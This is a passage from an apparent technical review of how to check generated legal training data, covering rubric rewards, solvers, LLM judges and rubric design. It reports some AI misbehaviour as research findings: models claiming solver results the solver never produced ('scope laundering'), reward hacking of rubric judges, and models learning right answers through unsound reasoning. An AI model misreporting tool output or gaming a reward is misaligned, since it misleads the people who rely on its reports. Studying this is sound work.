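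In the test, each method picked the best of five answers for each of 1,000 Chinese tort cases (claims for harm such as injury). GPT-4o then scored the chosen answers out of 100 on seven parts of the analysis.

| Selection method | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Average of the five answers | 45.4 |
| Rubric, order only | 46.3 |
| Rubric, non-redundancy only | 46.4 |
| Rubric, correctness only | 46.8 |
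| Rubric, completeness only | 47.4 |
| Rubric, all four criteria | 47.8 |
| General-purpose reward model (Skywork-Qwen) | 50.2 |
| Reward model trained on the rubric's preferences | 50.5 |

Choosing answers with the rubric scores 2.4 points higher than choosing at random, but only 1.4 points higher than choosing by correctness alone. The reward model trained on the rubric does better, but a general-purpose reward model that uses no legal rubric comes within 0.3 points of it. Cai, Dai and colleagues note that their model needed much less training data. Still, the legal rubric adds little here to the selection of sound arguments. Even the answers their reward model chose scored only 31 out of 100 for identifying the right statutes.

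A second experiment is more informative about final answers. Cai, Dai and colleagues fine-tuned a model and then trained two versions of it with reinforcement learning. One version was rewarded for its final answer and the other for its reasoning, as scored by the reward model.

| Part of the analysis | Fine-tuning only | Final-answer reward | Reasoning reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in dispute | 39.0 | 36.5 | 37.3 |
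| Statutes | 39.4 | 37.9 | 39.6 |
| Liability | 35.1 | 35.6 | 35.2 |
| Damages | 35.2 | 34.0 | 36.7 |
| Judgment | 36.1 | 37.6 | 38.5 |
| Overall, including the parties | 56.0 | 55.3 | 56.4 |

Rewarding the final answer improved the judgment but made the model worse at identifying the points in dispute and the statutes. This is consistent with the model learning to reach right answers through worse reasoning. The reasoning reward improved the judgment more and kept the statute score steady, but the score for points in dispute still fell. Differences of a point or two could be partly noise.

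Language models produced nearly all of these scores. Legal experts shaped the criteria, but the paper does not mention lawyers checking the reasoning scores from the rubric or GPT-4o.

### Unilaw-R1: reasoning graded against an answer key

Cai, Zhao and colleagues first checked the traces by matching their final answers, then used DeepSeek-V3 to improve some of them. The model rewrote a tenth of the traces that had passed, under a prompt that told it not to worry about whether the analysis was correct. For a tenth of the responses that had failed, they gave the model the right answer and had it write an explanation. A model that already knows the answer can write an argument that is plausible but unsound.

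DeepSeek-V3 then screened all the traces on five criteria. A trace had to be coherent and lead to the right answer, contain no contradictions, discuss every option, state its citations clearly, and follow the question's instructions. None of these criteria explicitly requires the cited law to be correct or the facts to meet its conditions.

The next stage was reinforcement learning, with a reward that included a score for legal validity:

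$$R = 0.9A + 0.1F + 0.1L$$

Here $A$ is 1 if the final answer is right, $F$ is 1 if the format is right, and $L$ is a grader's score of 0, 1 or 2 for the reasoning. A well-formatted right answer gets 1.0 even if its reasoning scores 0, while a wrong answer gets at most 0.3.

The validity score has a small weight, but it can strongly influence training on questions that the model always gets right. The training method compares several answers to the same question and expresses each reward as a number of standard deviations from the group's average. Suppose all four answers in a group are right, but only one has valid reasoning. Their rewards are 1.2, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0, which become 1.73 for the valid answer and −0.58 for each of the others. A gap of 0.9 instead of 0.2 would give the same result. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, the correctness of the final answer affects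 the rewards more than the validity score does.

The grader is a problem because it is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model the training started from, which scored only 29.9% on the paper's own set of exam questions. Its answer key gives only the correct options, so it can check whether the reasoning reaches the right option but must judge the legal steps without a reference.

Adding the validity score made the model learn faster and answer more questions correctly. Cai, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate the steps themselves. They reviewed exam questions by hand but do not report having a lawyer check the traces or the validity scores.

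### Translating the law into logic

A program called a solver could check the steps of a legal argument if someone first translated the law and the facts into formal logic. A solver determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. To test whether a conclusion $H$ follows from premises $P$, it looks for a way to make $P$ true and $H$ false. If there is none, $H$ follows from $P$.

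Wang and colleagues tried this with 610 examples from their relabelled set of confidentiality agreements. Each example pairs a contract clause with a statement that follows from it, contradicts it, or is undetermined. They compared three set-ups:

- The model reads the text and chooses a label, with either a simple or a more structured prompt.
- The model translates the text into logic, then chooses the label itself.
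- The model translates the text into logic and writes code for Z3, a solver, which determines the label.

| Model | Text, simple prompt | Text, structured prompt | Logic, model chooses | Logic, solver decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 53.2% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 62.2% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 66.0% | 58.8% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 65.1% | 61.5% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
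| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Labelling every example "undetermined" would score 48%. The solver beat the simple prompt only for Claude. Broken code partly explains this. After three rounds of repair, 23.6% of DeepSeek's programs and 28.7% of Llama's were still unusable, while all of Claude's worked. But DeepSeek's accuracy was only about 59% even on the examples where its code worked.

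The solver looks better as a filter, because it is strict. With the simple prompt, GPT-OSS accepted about 36% of the undetermined statements as following from the clause, and with the solver about 17%. For Qwen the share fell from 54% to 26%, and for DeepSeek from 25% to 2%. The cost is that the solver also turned away more sound inferences. GPT-OSS labelled sound inferences as undetermined in 6.5% of all examples with the simple prompt and 18.1% with the solver. (The published error breakdowns for Claude and Llama don't add up to their error rates, so they are no use for this comparison.)

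The high scores for models that choose the label themselves call for some caution. The prompt told these models to get the label by running the solver, but they often gave a label that the solver did not produce from the same formulas. This happened in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS and 52.5% for Qwen (28.6% when broken code is excluded). Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". A training example that reports a solver's result therefore doesn't prove that a solver ran, so the developer has to run the code.

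The solver's result depends on the translation. In one example, a clause requires a party to return all materials on request, and the statement to test is that the receiving party may keep some confidential information afterwards. The translation added rules about permissions and about obligations that survive the contract, none of which were in the clause. Some additions were expected, because the prompt had asked the models to write out assumptions from the legal context, but a solver treats every assumption it receives as true. People also find it hard to decide whether a statement follows or is undetermined. Two annotators agreed on 81% of the labels, and most of their disagreements, which a logician settled, were about this distinction.

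The section 1384 item shows both the promise and the risk. A careful translation of the rule for a marriage $m$ would be:

$$\text{EndsInDivorce}(m) \rightarrow \text{GainsDate}(m) = \text{PetitionDate}(m)$$

The facts include a petition and a death but no divorce, so the solver could not derive the date, which would expose the missing step. But if the model also added the assumption that a petition always ends in divorce, the solver would accept the flawed argument. To catch such an assumption, someone would have to compare every formula in every training example with the law, whereas people checking the Riemann proof had to read only the theorem's statement.

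Wang and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a way to reduce that work. The solver would find the smallest set of extra assumptions needed to settle the conclusion, and a lawyer would decide whether to accept them. For the section 1384 item, the lawyer would have to decide whether the section also covers a marriage that ends in death while a divorce is pending, and whether this divorce would have gone through.

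## Check the conclusion with an LLM judge

An answer can pass all the earlier checks and still reach the wrong conclusion, for instance because it overlooks an exception in another statute. Finding such errors requires knowledge of the law around the question, and lawyers take a long time to do it. Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) had three legal experts grade 50 answers from *LEXAM*, a benchmark made from Swiss law exams, which took each expert about ten hours. Grading all the models' answers to the benchmark with GPT-4o cost about $100. Whether an LLM judge can replace the experts depends on the judge's instructions, on the answers, and on whether the question has one right answer.

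### What the judge receives and returns

The prompt for an LLM judge contains the question, the response, scoring instructions, and usually a reference answer from a person or a court. The LEXAM judge receives a professor's model answer, explains how the response differs from it, and then gives one score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. A response that covers two of four points should get about 0.5. The judge should generally lower the score for anything that the reference lacks, unless it is certain that the addition is correct and relevant. Some references also label points with a plus, a minus, or both. A plus means that the response must affirm the point, a minus that it must deny it, and both that a sound argument either way is acceptable.

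If the judge gives only a single score, an answer with a wrong conclusion can pass the filter. The invented answer about the landlord gets the statute, the deadline and the dates right, and only the $3,000 and the attorney's fees wrong. A judge that awards points in proportion to how much of the answer is correct might give it 0.6, and a filter with a cut-off of 0.5 would keep it.

*AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had models write judgments for Chinese appeal cases and used an LLM judge to give each judgment four scores from 0 to 5, for the verdict, the facts, the law and the logic. The verdict score must be 0 if the model affirms a decision that the real court reversed, or reverses one that the court affirmed. A filter can use a separate verdict score like this to discard an answer with the wrong outcome, however good the rest is.

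Developers of generated data often have no independent reference answer. If a model wrote an answer from a statute, the only answer available is the one that needs checking, and a second answer from the same model may repeat its mistakes. For examples generated from court judgments, the court's decision can serve as the reference. The LLM judges in the studies below all had a reference answer or at least the real outcome, so an LLM judge without either will probably do worse than they did.

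### What kappa and rank correlation measure

Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its verdicts with a lawyer's, but the plain agreement rate is misleading when most answers are good. Suppose that a lawyer accepts 90 of 100 answers and the judge also accepts 90. If the judge picked its 90 at random, the two would still agree on about 82, accepting 81 together and rejecting 1. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds this chance level:

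$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the lawyer and the judge agree on 86 answers, kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.22. The judge has then caught only 3 of the 10 answers the lawyer rejected, a recall of 30%. For scores on a scale, weighted kappa counts scores of 7 and 8 as a smaller disagreement than scores of 2 and 8.

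A rank correlation, such as Spearman's, compares only the order in which two graders place the answers. It is 1 if the order is the same and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. It can't show whether one grader is more lenient. A judge that scores every answer three points higher than a lawyer does has a perfect rank correlation with that lawyer, yet a filter that keeps everything the judge scores above 5 would keep answers the lawyer scored at 3. The developer can fix this by raising the cut-off, but no cut-off helps if the judge gives good and bad answers the same score.

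### How closely judges match people

The worst result comes from *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates draft a judgment and need 50 points out of 100 to pass. The official committee and GPT-4o each marked the models' judgments. GPT-4o used criteria drawn from the committee's documents and a list of the correct findings. Each cell below gives the committee's score first and GPT-4o's second.

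| | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal provisions, out of 30 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts, out of 30 | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Structure of the judgment, out of 20 | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Logic or wording of the ruling, out of 10 | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language, out of 10 | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| Total | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

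GPT-4o, the LLM judge, comfortably passed all three judgments, though the committee failed them all. The committee found provisions that don't exist, real provisions applied to the wrong points, and, in the judgment GPT-4.1 wrote, a legal problem that the case did not contain. A higher cut-off would not have helped, because GPT-4o scored the best and worst judgments only 5 points apart, compared with the committee's 29, and ranked Claude's above GPT-4.1's.

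The study covered one case and three documents, and the committee knew that AI had written them, which may have made it harsher. But harshness probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 0 and 28 on legal provisions. GPT-4o also couldn't look up the law. Karp and colleagues mention an invented Article 514(4) of the procurement act, which a lookup would have caught before any judge read the text.

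Judges did much better on the 50 answers in LEXAM. The three experts, all co-authors of the paper, graded the answers from 0 to 10. Their scores differed by 1.95 points on average, and their weighted kappa was 0.49. Fan and colleagues then tested whether a judge could replace one expert. They omitted each expert in turn, averaged the other two experts' scores, and checked whether the judge or the omitted expert was closer to that average. The table shows nine of their twelve settings and a baseline that gives every answer the same score.

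| Judge | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% |
| Lowest score from GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS 120B | 76% |
| Lowest score from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% |
| Lowest score from GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53% |
| Always 3 out of 10 | 51% |

The best judges were clearly closer to the other experts than a single expert was. Qwen3-32B was barely better than giving every answer a 3.

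Taking the lowest score from several weak judges worked better than using any one of them alone, probably because different judges miss different faults. But it also lowers the scores of good answers. GPT-5's answers averaged between 76 and 78 out of 100 when GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen3-32B judged them alone, but 70 when only the lowest score counted. A filter based on the lowest score lets any one judge reject an answer, so it needs a lower cut-off than a filter based on a single judge.

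For AppellateGen, four legal experts reviewed 50 cases that DeepSeek-V3.2 had judged.

| What the judge and the experts assessed | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Affirm or reverse | Cohen's kappa | 0.452 |
| Verdict score | Rank correlation | 0.770 |
| Logic score | Rank correlation | 0.710 |
| Law score | Rank correlation | 0.630 |
| Facts score | Rank correlation | 0.453 |

Yang and colleagues call the kappa substantial, but values between 0.41 and 0.60 are usually labelled moderate. The courts had reversed half of the cases in the full test set. If the LLM judge and the experts each labelled about half of the 50 as reversals, a kappa of 0.452 means they agreed on about 73%, which is low given that a judgment should state its outcome outright. The high correlation for the verdict may be due in large part to the rule that a wrong outcome scores 0.

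The facts score has the weakest correlation. A judgment can earn a good facts score only if it includes the new evidence from the appeal, so the LLM judge has to notice what is missing. The same difficulty made "not found" the hard label when checking support. The paper doesn't report how well the four experts agreed on these scores, so the low correlation could come from a poor judge or a vague criterion.

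*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom et al., 2026) reports the error rates needed to assess a filter. The study used questions about fire-safety rules that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency. Given the agency's official answer, GPT-4o scored a model's answer 1 if it judged the answer correct and sufficiently complete, and 0 if not. Two of the paper's authors rated the same answers. The table gives percentages of all answers.

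| | Judge passed | Judge failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct according to the human raters | 61.2 | 10.8 | 72.0 |
| Wrong according to the human raters | 0.9 | 27.1 | 28.0 |

The judge's false acceptance rate is about 3% (0.9 out of 28.0), and its false rejection rate is 15% (10.8 out of 72.0). Kappa is about 0.74. Used as a filter, this judge would cut the share of wrong answers from 28% to 1.4% and discard about one correct answer in seven.

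These are the best figures of the four studies, but the conditions were easy. The raters had no special legal training and worked from the same official answer as the judge. An error in that answer would mislead both the raters and the judge, and when Lu and colleagues reviewed LawBench, they found many errors in answers from consultation sites.

### Why one judge can be both lenient and strict

GPT-4o served as a judge in three of these studies. It scored the Polish judgments 51 to 77 points out of 100 higher than the committee did. In LEXAM, its scores were 1.19 points out of 10 above the experts' average. On the Korean questions it was too strict. The same model can therefore be lenient in one study and too strict in another. Models also differ from each other when given the same prompt. On the LEXAM answers, DeepSeek-R1's scores were 0.69 points above the experts' average, Gemini 2.5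 Pro's were 0.33 below it and Claude 4 Sonnet's were 0.39 below it.

The instructions probably explain part of the difference. Under the Korean prompt, the judge gives a yes or no after comparing the answer with an official one, which is often short. Chae and colleagues found that the judge failed some correct answers for giving too little detail, and others for giving details that the official answer lacked. The LEXAM prompt links the score to the share of the reference covered and specifies what to penalise. The Polish prompt describes each criterion and its maximum score but not how many points to deduct for an error. It also includes an instruction to read with the critical eye of a senior judge, which evidently had little effect. A developer who wants a stricter judge should list the faults that lose points, such as citing a provision that doesn't apply, instead of telling it to be severe.

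A reference that lists mainly outcomes can also make an LLM judge lenient. The Polish list covers points like whether the appeal was on time, who should win and who pays the costs. The committee considered Claude's ruling formally correct but its reasoning inconsistent and flawed. An LLM judge that compares the ruling with the list can give it a high score without noticing the flaws in its reasoning.

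The human graders in these studies also had different tasks. In LEXAM and the Korean study, they compared answers with the same reference the judge used, so their agreement with the judge shows mainly that it can follow an answer key. The Polish committee applied the standard it uses for people who want to decide real disputes. The Polish test is much smaller, but it comes closer to showing whether a demanding lawyer would accept the answer, which is what a developer wants to know.

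An average can hide where a judge is lenient. These are mean scores out of 100 that three judges gave to the LEXAM answers of a strong, a middling and a weak model:

| Answers written by | GPT-4o as judge | DeepSeek-V3 as judge | Qwen3-32B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82 | 74 | 76 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 53 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 18 | 25 |

Qwen3-32B grades the best answers more strictly than GPT-4o does but gives the worst ones more than twice as many points. For a filter, leniency towards bad answers matters most because those are the answers it should remove. Developers should therefore measure each new judge's false acceptance rate on answers that lawyers have rejected, instead of relying on the average difference between judge and lawyer. The judges in these four studies date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do better.

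### Own answers and long answers

A judge may prefer its own answers. Fan and colleagues report this bias for Qwen3-32B, but most of the apparent self-preference looks like general leniency. Qwen3-32B gave its own answers 57 points on average, while GPT-4o gave them 46 and DeepSeek-V3 gave them 45. But it also scored 31 of the 36 models in the results higher than the other two judges did. Its scores were 11 points above GPT-4o's for its own answers, about the same amount above for Phi-4's, and 16 points above for GPT-OSS 20B's.

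GPT-4o shows no clear preference for its own work in these studies. It gave its own LEXAM answers 66 points, and the other two judges gave them 66 and 67. The answers Chae and colleagues used to check their judge also came from GPT-4o, which graded them too strictly. When GPT-4o had to choose between the agency's answer and one it had written with the right statutes in the prompt, it chose the agency's about 82% of the time. In all of these tests except possibly the last, the judge had a reference answer. Self-preference could be stronger without one, so it is still sensible to use a different model as the judge from the one that wrote the answers.

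The evidence that LLM judges favor longer answers is weaker. In the Polish exam, GPT-4o gave its top score to Claude's judgment, which was the longest at over 3,500 words, although the committee preferred GPT-4.1's. Karp and colleagues conclude that the judge overvalued length and style, but three documents are too few to separate the effect of length from other differences. Yang and colleagues compared their judge with experts partly because of this concern. Their correlations don't show whether the judge favored length either, because longer judgments may also have been better. A developer can test for the bias by padding sound answers with repetition and checking whether the scores rise.

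When a judge compares two answers, their order may also affect its verdict. Scoring each answer separately avoids this problem, even when the aim is to build preference pairs.

### Questions on which lawyers disagree

The comparisons so far treat the lawyers' average, or a reference answer, as correct. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn et al., 2026) examines what happens when lawyers disagree for good reasons. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council and 26 LLM judges graded the same 15 essay answers, and all of them had the question, the official grading rules and a model answer.

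The examiners and the judges gave similar scores on ten answers. The other five concerned a company director's authority. Under section 1023 of the Civil and Commercial Code, the company is generally not bound, but section 1023/1 makes an exception to protect people who acted in good faith. Some candidates reached the right result without citing section 1023/1, which decides the case. Under the grading rules, a right answer gets 0 to 1 point if its reasoning is unusable and 7 to 8 if its reasoning is good, but the rules don't specify which range applies when the decisive citation is missing. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 points, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

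Akarajaradwong and colleagues classified the 26 judges by their average score on three of the disputed answers. Twenty-two, including models of every size, vendor and price level in the test, were in or near the majority's range. Three were between the majority and the minority. The remaining judge, GPT-5.4 Nano, averaged 2.3 but did not stay consistently within the minority's range, so no judge reproduced the minority reading.

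Three leading models, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, agreed with each other far more than the examiners did. Across all 15 answers, Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa that works for several graders, was 0.77 for the models and 0.36 for the examiners. The models shared one reading of an open question, so a developer who saw only the 0.77 could wrongly conclude that the answers were easy to grade.

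The 26 judges are weaker evidence than 26 independent judges would be. If each judge independently had a one-in-three chance of taking the minority reading, the chance that none would take it would be $(2/3)^{26}$, or about 1 in 38,000. But judges are not independent. The nine judges in Kohli's study were equivalent to about two independent votes, and with two votes the chance is 44%. The disputed answers also came from a single question. The 26-judge study therefore can't show that models always side with the majority, but it does show that a larger panel may not bring in the missing view when the models share a reading.

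Selecting a judge for its agreement with lawyers makes this worse. Suppose the three examiners give an answer 7, 7 and 1.5 points, for an average of 5.2. A judge that gives it 7 is 1.8 points from the average, and one that gives it 1.5 is 3.7 points from it. The first looks more accurate, although both match a qualified examiner exactly. The LEXAM test has the same tendency because it compares each judge with an average of two experts.

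### How a filter removes minority positions

The Thai examiners disagreed about how to grade a missing citation, but lawyers also disagree about the law itself. One LEXAM question involves a contract between A and B, who live in Switzerland, and C, who lives in France. The contract has an arbitration clause, and B wants to start arbitration against A. The question is whether Switzerland's Private International Law Act applies. The act requires at least one party from outside the country. The professor follows a Swiss Federal Tribunal decision that only the parties to the proceedings count. A and B both live in Switzerland, so under that rule the act does not apply. The professor notes that this point is disputed.

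A response could defend the minority view that C counts as a party to the contract. This would contradict the reference answer, and the judge is instructed to penalise such a deviation unless it is certain that the response is correct. Since 2021, however, Article 176(1) of the act has referred to the parties to the arbitration agreement, which include C, so the minority view is now law. A filter using this reference answer would have discarded the minority view when it was defensible, and would now penalise answers that are right on this point. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the law may have made some of their reference answers outdated.

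Even a moderate bias can change a training set considerably. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes 1,000 sound answers to disputed questions, 700 for the majority view and 300 for the minority view. If the judge accepts 90% of the majority answers and 30% of the minority answers, it keeps 630 and 90. The minority share falls from 30% to 12.5%, and a model trained on the result may treat open questions as nearly settled. None of these studies measured this effect in real training data, so its size is unknown.

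The sources are a better guide to which questions are open than disagreement among LLM judges, which may all give the majority view. A question may be open if there is a dissenting opinion, if two courts read a statute differently, or if a commentary calls the point disputed. The reference can then carry a mark like the combined plus and minus in LEXAM, and the LLM judge can assess whether the answer cites real authority and deals with the opposing view, instead of which side it takes.

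A developer can test whether this works by picking questions with a known split, having lawyers approve a sound answer for each side, and comparing how often the judge wrongly rejects each side's answers. If the judge rejects many more of the minority answers, the developer can stop applying its verdict on the conclusion to approved answers on open questions, while keeping the checks on citations, support and reasoning.

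## Check rubrics used as training rewards

A developer has to check the rubric as well as the question, because a criterion that misstates the law gives extra reward to every answer that repeats the misstatement, and training then makes such answers more common. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, had their model write 16 answers to each question, so one faulty criterion could reward the same mistake up to 16 times.

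### Scoring one answer

Many rubrics have negative criteria, which describe faults. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a version of the earlier reward formula that credits an answer for avoiding them:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion describes the answer and 0 if not. The result is always between 0 and 1. This is how an invented rubric would score the ten-line answer about the landlord's deposit:

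| Criterion | Weight | Describes the answer? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the deadline as 30 days | +4 | Yes | 4 |
| Finds that the list came too late | +4 | Yes | 4 |
| States that a late landlord may keep no part of the deposit | +6 | Yes | 6 |
| Treats bad faith as a separate condition that needs its own evidence | +6 | No | 0 |
| Cites a case that does not exist | −7 | Yes | 0 |
| Awards attorney's fees | −3 | Yes | 0 |

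The answer earns 14 of 30 points, a score of 0.47, and a fully correct answer scores 1. The next table shows how both answers score, with and without the two negative criteria, if the fourth criterion instead reads "States that a landlord who sends the list late has acted in bad faith".

| Rubric | Flawed answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria sound | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Fourth criterion wrong | 0.67 | 0.80 |
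| All criteria sound, no negative criteria | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Fourth criterion wrong, no negative criteria | 1.00 | 0.70 |

In the second row, the correct answer still scores higher than the flawed one, but an answer whose only mistake is the one about bad faith would score 1, which is higher than the correct answer's score. Training compares answers to the same question, so even a slightly higher score favours the mistake. In the last row, the answer with the invented case gets full marks.

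A criterion can also have the wrong sign. Gunjal and colleagues describe their "pitfall" criteria as positive statements, such as that the response avoids misinformation, which earn credit when they are true of the answer. Their printed science example fits that description, but an answer meets their printed medical example by failing to mention the risks of correcting a patient's blood acidity too fast. If the judge reads both literally, giving them the same sign scores one of them backwards. A developer can easily find such errors by scoring an answer known to be good and checking each criterion on which it loses points.

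### How Autodata writes legal rubrics

In Autodata, the system that Kulikov and colleagues used to generate their legal questions, an AI agent takes one document at a time and directs four steps:

1. An extractor decides whether the document contains a legal principle that could apply to other facts. If so, it lists the issues, facts and holdings.
2. A writer, which the paper also calls the challenger, invents a new client with a similar problem. It writes the client's question and a rubric of 15 to 25 weighted criteria.
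3. A small model (the "weak solver") answers the question five times, and a model about 100 times larger (the "strong solver") answers it three times. A judge scores all eight answers against the rubric.
4. A loop judge studies the scores and the rubric. It accepts the item or sends it back to the writer with a suggestion.

Of 7,800 documents, 5,700 produced a usable first draft and 2,800 led to an accepted item, after five rounds on average. The first drafts were too hard for the small model, which averaged 15.9% on them and on many questions scored zero in at least four of its five attempts. The model can't learn from five equal scores, because no answer is rated better than another. On the accepted items, the small model averaged 28.3%, and the typical spread between its scores on the same question rose from 7.9 to 12.6 points. The large model's average hardly changed, at about 70%.

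Kulikov and colleagues then trained one copy of the small model on the 2,800 accepted items and another on 2,800 first drafts. They tested both on the legal half of PRBench, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025). Lawyers wrote the 500 legal questions and their rubrics, and the hardest 250 questions form a separate subset.

| Model | All, GPT-5 grading | Hard, GPT-5 grading | All, Kimi grading | Hard, Kimi grading |
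|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, no further training | 0.280 | 0.167 | 0.245 | 0.145 |
| Large model, no further training | 0.404 | 0.277 | 0.358 | 0.226 |
| Small model, first drafts | 0.377 | 0.253 | 0.343 | 0.233 |
| Small model, accepted items | 0.441 | 0.315 | 0.393 | 0.266 |

The small model trained on accepted items beat the much larger one under both graders. When GPT-5 graded, the first drafts alone produced about 60% of the gain (0.097 of 0.161), and the loop added the rest.

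### What acceptance certifies

The loop judge's prompt, printed in the paper's appendix, instructs it to check whether the small model's scores vary, whether the large model does clearly better, and whether the rubric has structural faults, such as two tests in one criterion or eight criteria that restate one rule. The prompt doesn't instruct the judge to check that the criteria state the law correctly. The judge receives mainly scores and warning flags, and the printed list of what it receives doesn't include the court opinion.

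The writer model's prompt tells it to write criteria that can be answered from the document's holdings and facts, but this instruction doesn't check whether the model did so. None of the prompts tells a model to check whether a later court overruled the opinion.

The large model's answers offer some indirect protection against false criteria. If a criterion is false and the large model gets the law right, its answers will probably fail that criterion all three times, and the writer has instructions to drop skills on which the large model also fails. But a correct, very hard criterion produces the same pattern, and an error that both models make goes unnoticed. Even on accepted items, the large model missed about 30% of the available score. Kulikov and colleagues report no review of the rubrics by lawyers, so the number of false criteria among the roughly 48,000 in the accepted set is unknown.

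One model, Kimi-K2.6, wrote the rubrics, judged the items and supplied the rewards in training, so the trained model might have learned mainly to write answers that Kimi scores highly. Regrading the test answers with GPT-5 and having lawyers write the test's rubrics partly address this concern, but neither checks the training rubrics. A model could get better at covering the issues in 500 test questions and still learn false rules on subjects outside the test.

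PRBench is also not a fully independent test of the loop, because performance on PRBench is the stated goal in the loop judge's prompt. The loop shortened the questions from 1,569 to 900 characters on average, which made them more like PRBench's. Some of the loop's advantage over first drafts may come from that resemblance.

### Negative criteria and false citations

Kulikov and colleagues ran a similar pipeline on computer science papers and used an optimiser to rewrite its prompts. Over 233 attempts, the share of generated questions that separated the large model from the small one rose from 62.1% to 79.6%. One change removed all negative criteria, which had often misfired and lowered the large model's scores without separating the models better.

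The legal pipeline did not use this optimiser, and its rubric writer must include at least one negative criterion. But the optimiser's goal measures only how well a question separates two models, so a developer who used it for law could easily lose the negative criteria, and answers would then not be penalised for fabricated citations.

An LLM judge can't reliably catch false citations from memory, even when the rubric has a negative criterion for them. A program should therefore look up the citations in each answer during training and subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each one it can show to be false. Hu and colleagues tried rewarding the *share* of citations that were genuine, but a model can raise that share by adding real statutes, which wouldn't reduce a fixed penalty.

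The other criteria can go through the same support check as a generated answer. For example, "States that a late list proves bad faith" contains a claim that a checker can compare with the statute. The source must support the claim in a positive criterion, but for a negative one, such as "Asserts that the tenant can recover attorney's fees", it should contradict the claim or at least give no basis for it. The developer can then copy an answer that a lawyer has approved, remove a condition or add a false rule in each copy, and check whether the altered copies score lower on the rubric.

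### Model-written and expert rubrics

Experts' rubrics contain disputed criteria too. Akyürek and colleagues required each criterion to be correct and to test only one thing, and a second expert reviewed every rubric. An independent expert then agreed with 93.9% of the criteria in law and finance. If the other 6.1% were spread at random across rubrics of 17 criteria, about two-thirds of the rubrics would contain at least one. The disputed criteria probably cluster in fewer rubrics, and some of the objections may concern wording rather than substance.

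For *LexRubric* (2026), legal experts first agreed on common standards and then wrote criteria for each question. No two criteria in a rubric could test the same legal point. This rule is also useful for training, because repeating a criterion multiplies the effect of any error in it. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) also recommends removing overlapping criteria, which it lists as a common fault of model-written rubrics.

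The best comparison of the two kinds of rubric comes from medicine. Gunjal and colleagues trained copies of a seven-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 questions from HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations for which physicians wrote the rubrics. They then tested the copies on 1,000 other HealthBench questions.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Model-written rubrics, with a reference answer | 35.9% |
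| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Judge compares the answer with a reference, no rubric | 31.7% |
| Judge rates the answer alone | 23.9% |

Model-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians' when the model saw a reference answer, and worse without one, so the reference seems to matter more than who writes the criteria. But a rubric copied from a reference also copies its mistakes. One printed rubric requires the answer to recommend about 150 units of sodium bicarbonate. The reference answer gives a calculated need of 780 units, then recommends 150 as a prudent start without showing where that number comes from.

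GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards in these runs and also graded the test. Mahmoud and colleagues later found this judge easy to exploit, so the scores may be too high, although that affects every row of the table.

Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Compute as Teacher*, created rubrics without a human reference. Their model wrote eight answers, merged them into one, and derived yes-or-no criteria from the merged answer. On HealthBench, these rubrics worked about as well as physicians' rubrics for two of three small models, and better than direct judging for all three. However, the merged answer inherits any error that all eight answers share. On mathematics problems, where the team could check the answers, merging produced a right answer from eight wrong ones on only about 1% of questions. If all eight answers to a legal question treat lateness as bad faith, the rubric will probably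 contain the same error.

The evidence from law is less favourable to model-written rubrics. In *LegalRewardBench*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal questions and had people verify which was better. LLM judges then tried to pick the better answer under three conditions: with no help, after writing their own short rubric, or with a reference answer. The figures are percentages of correct choices.

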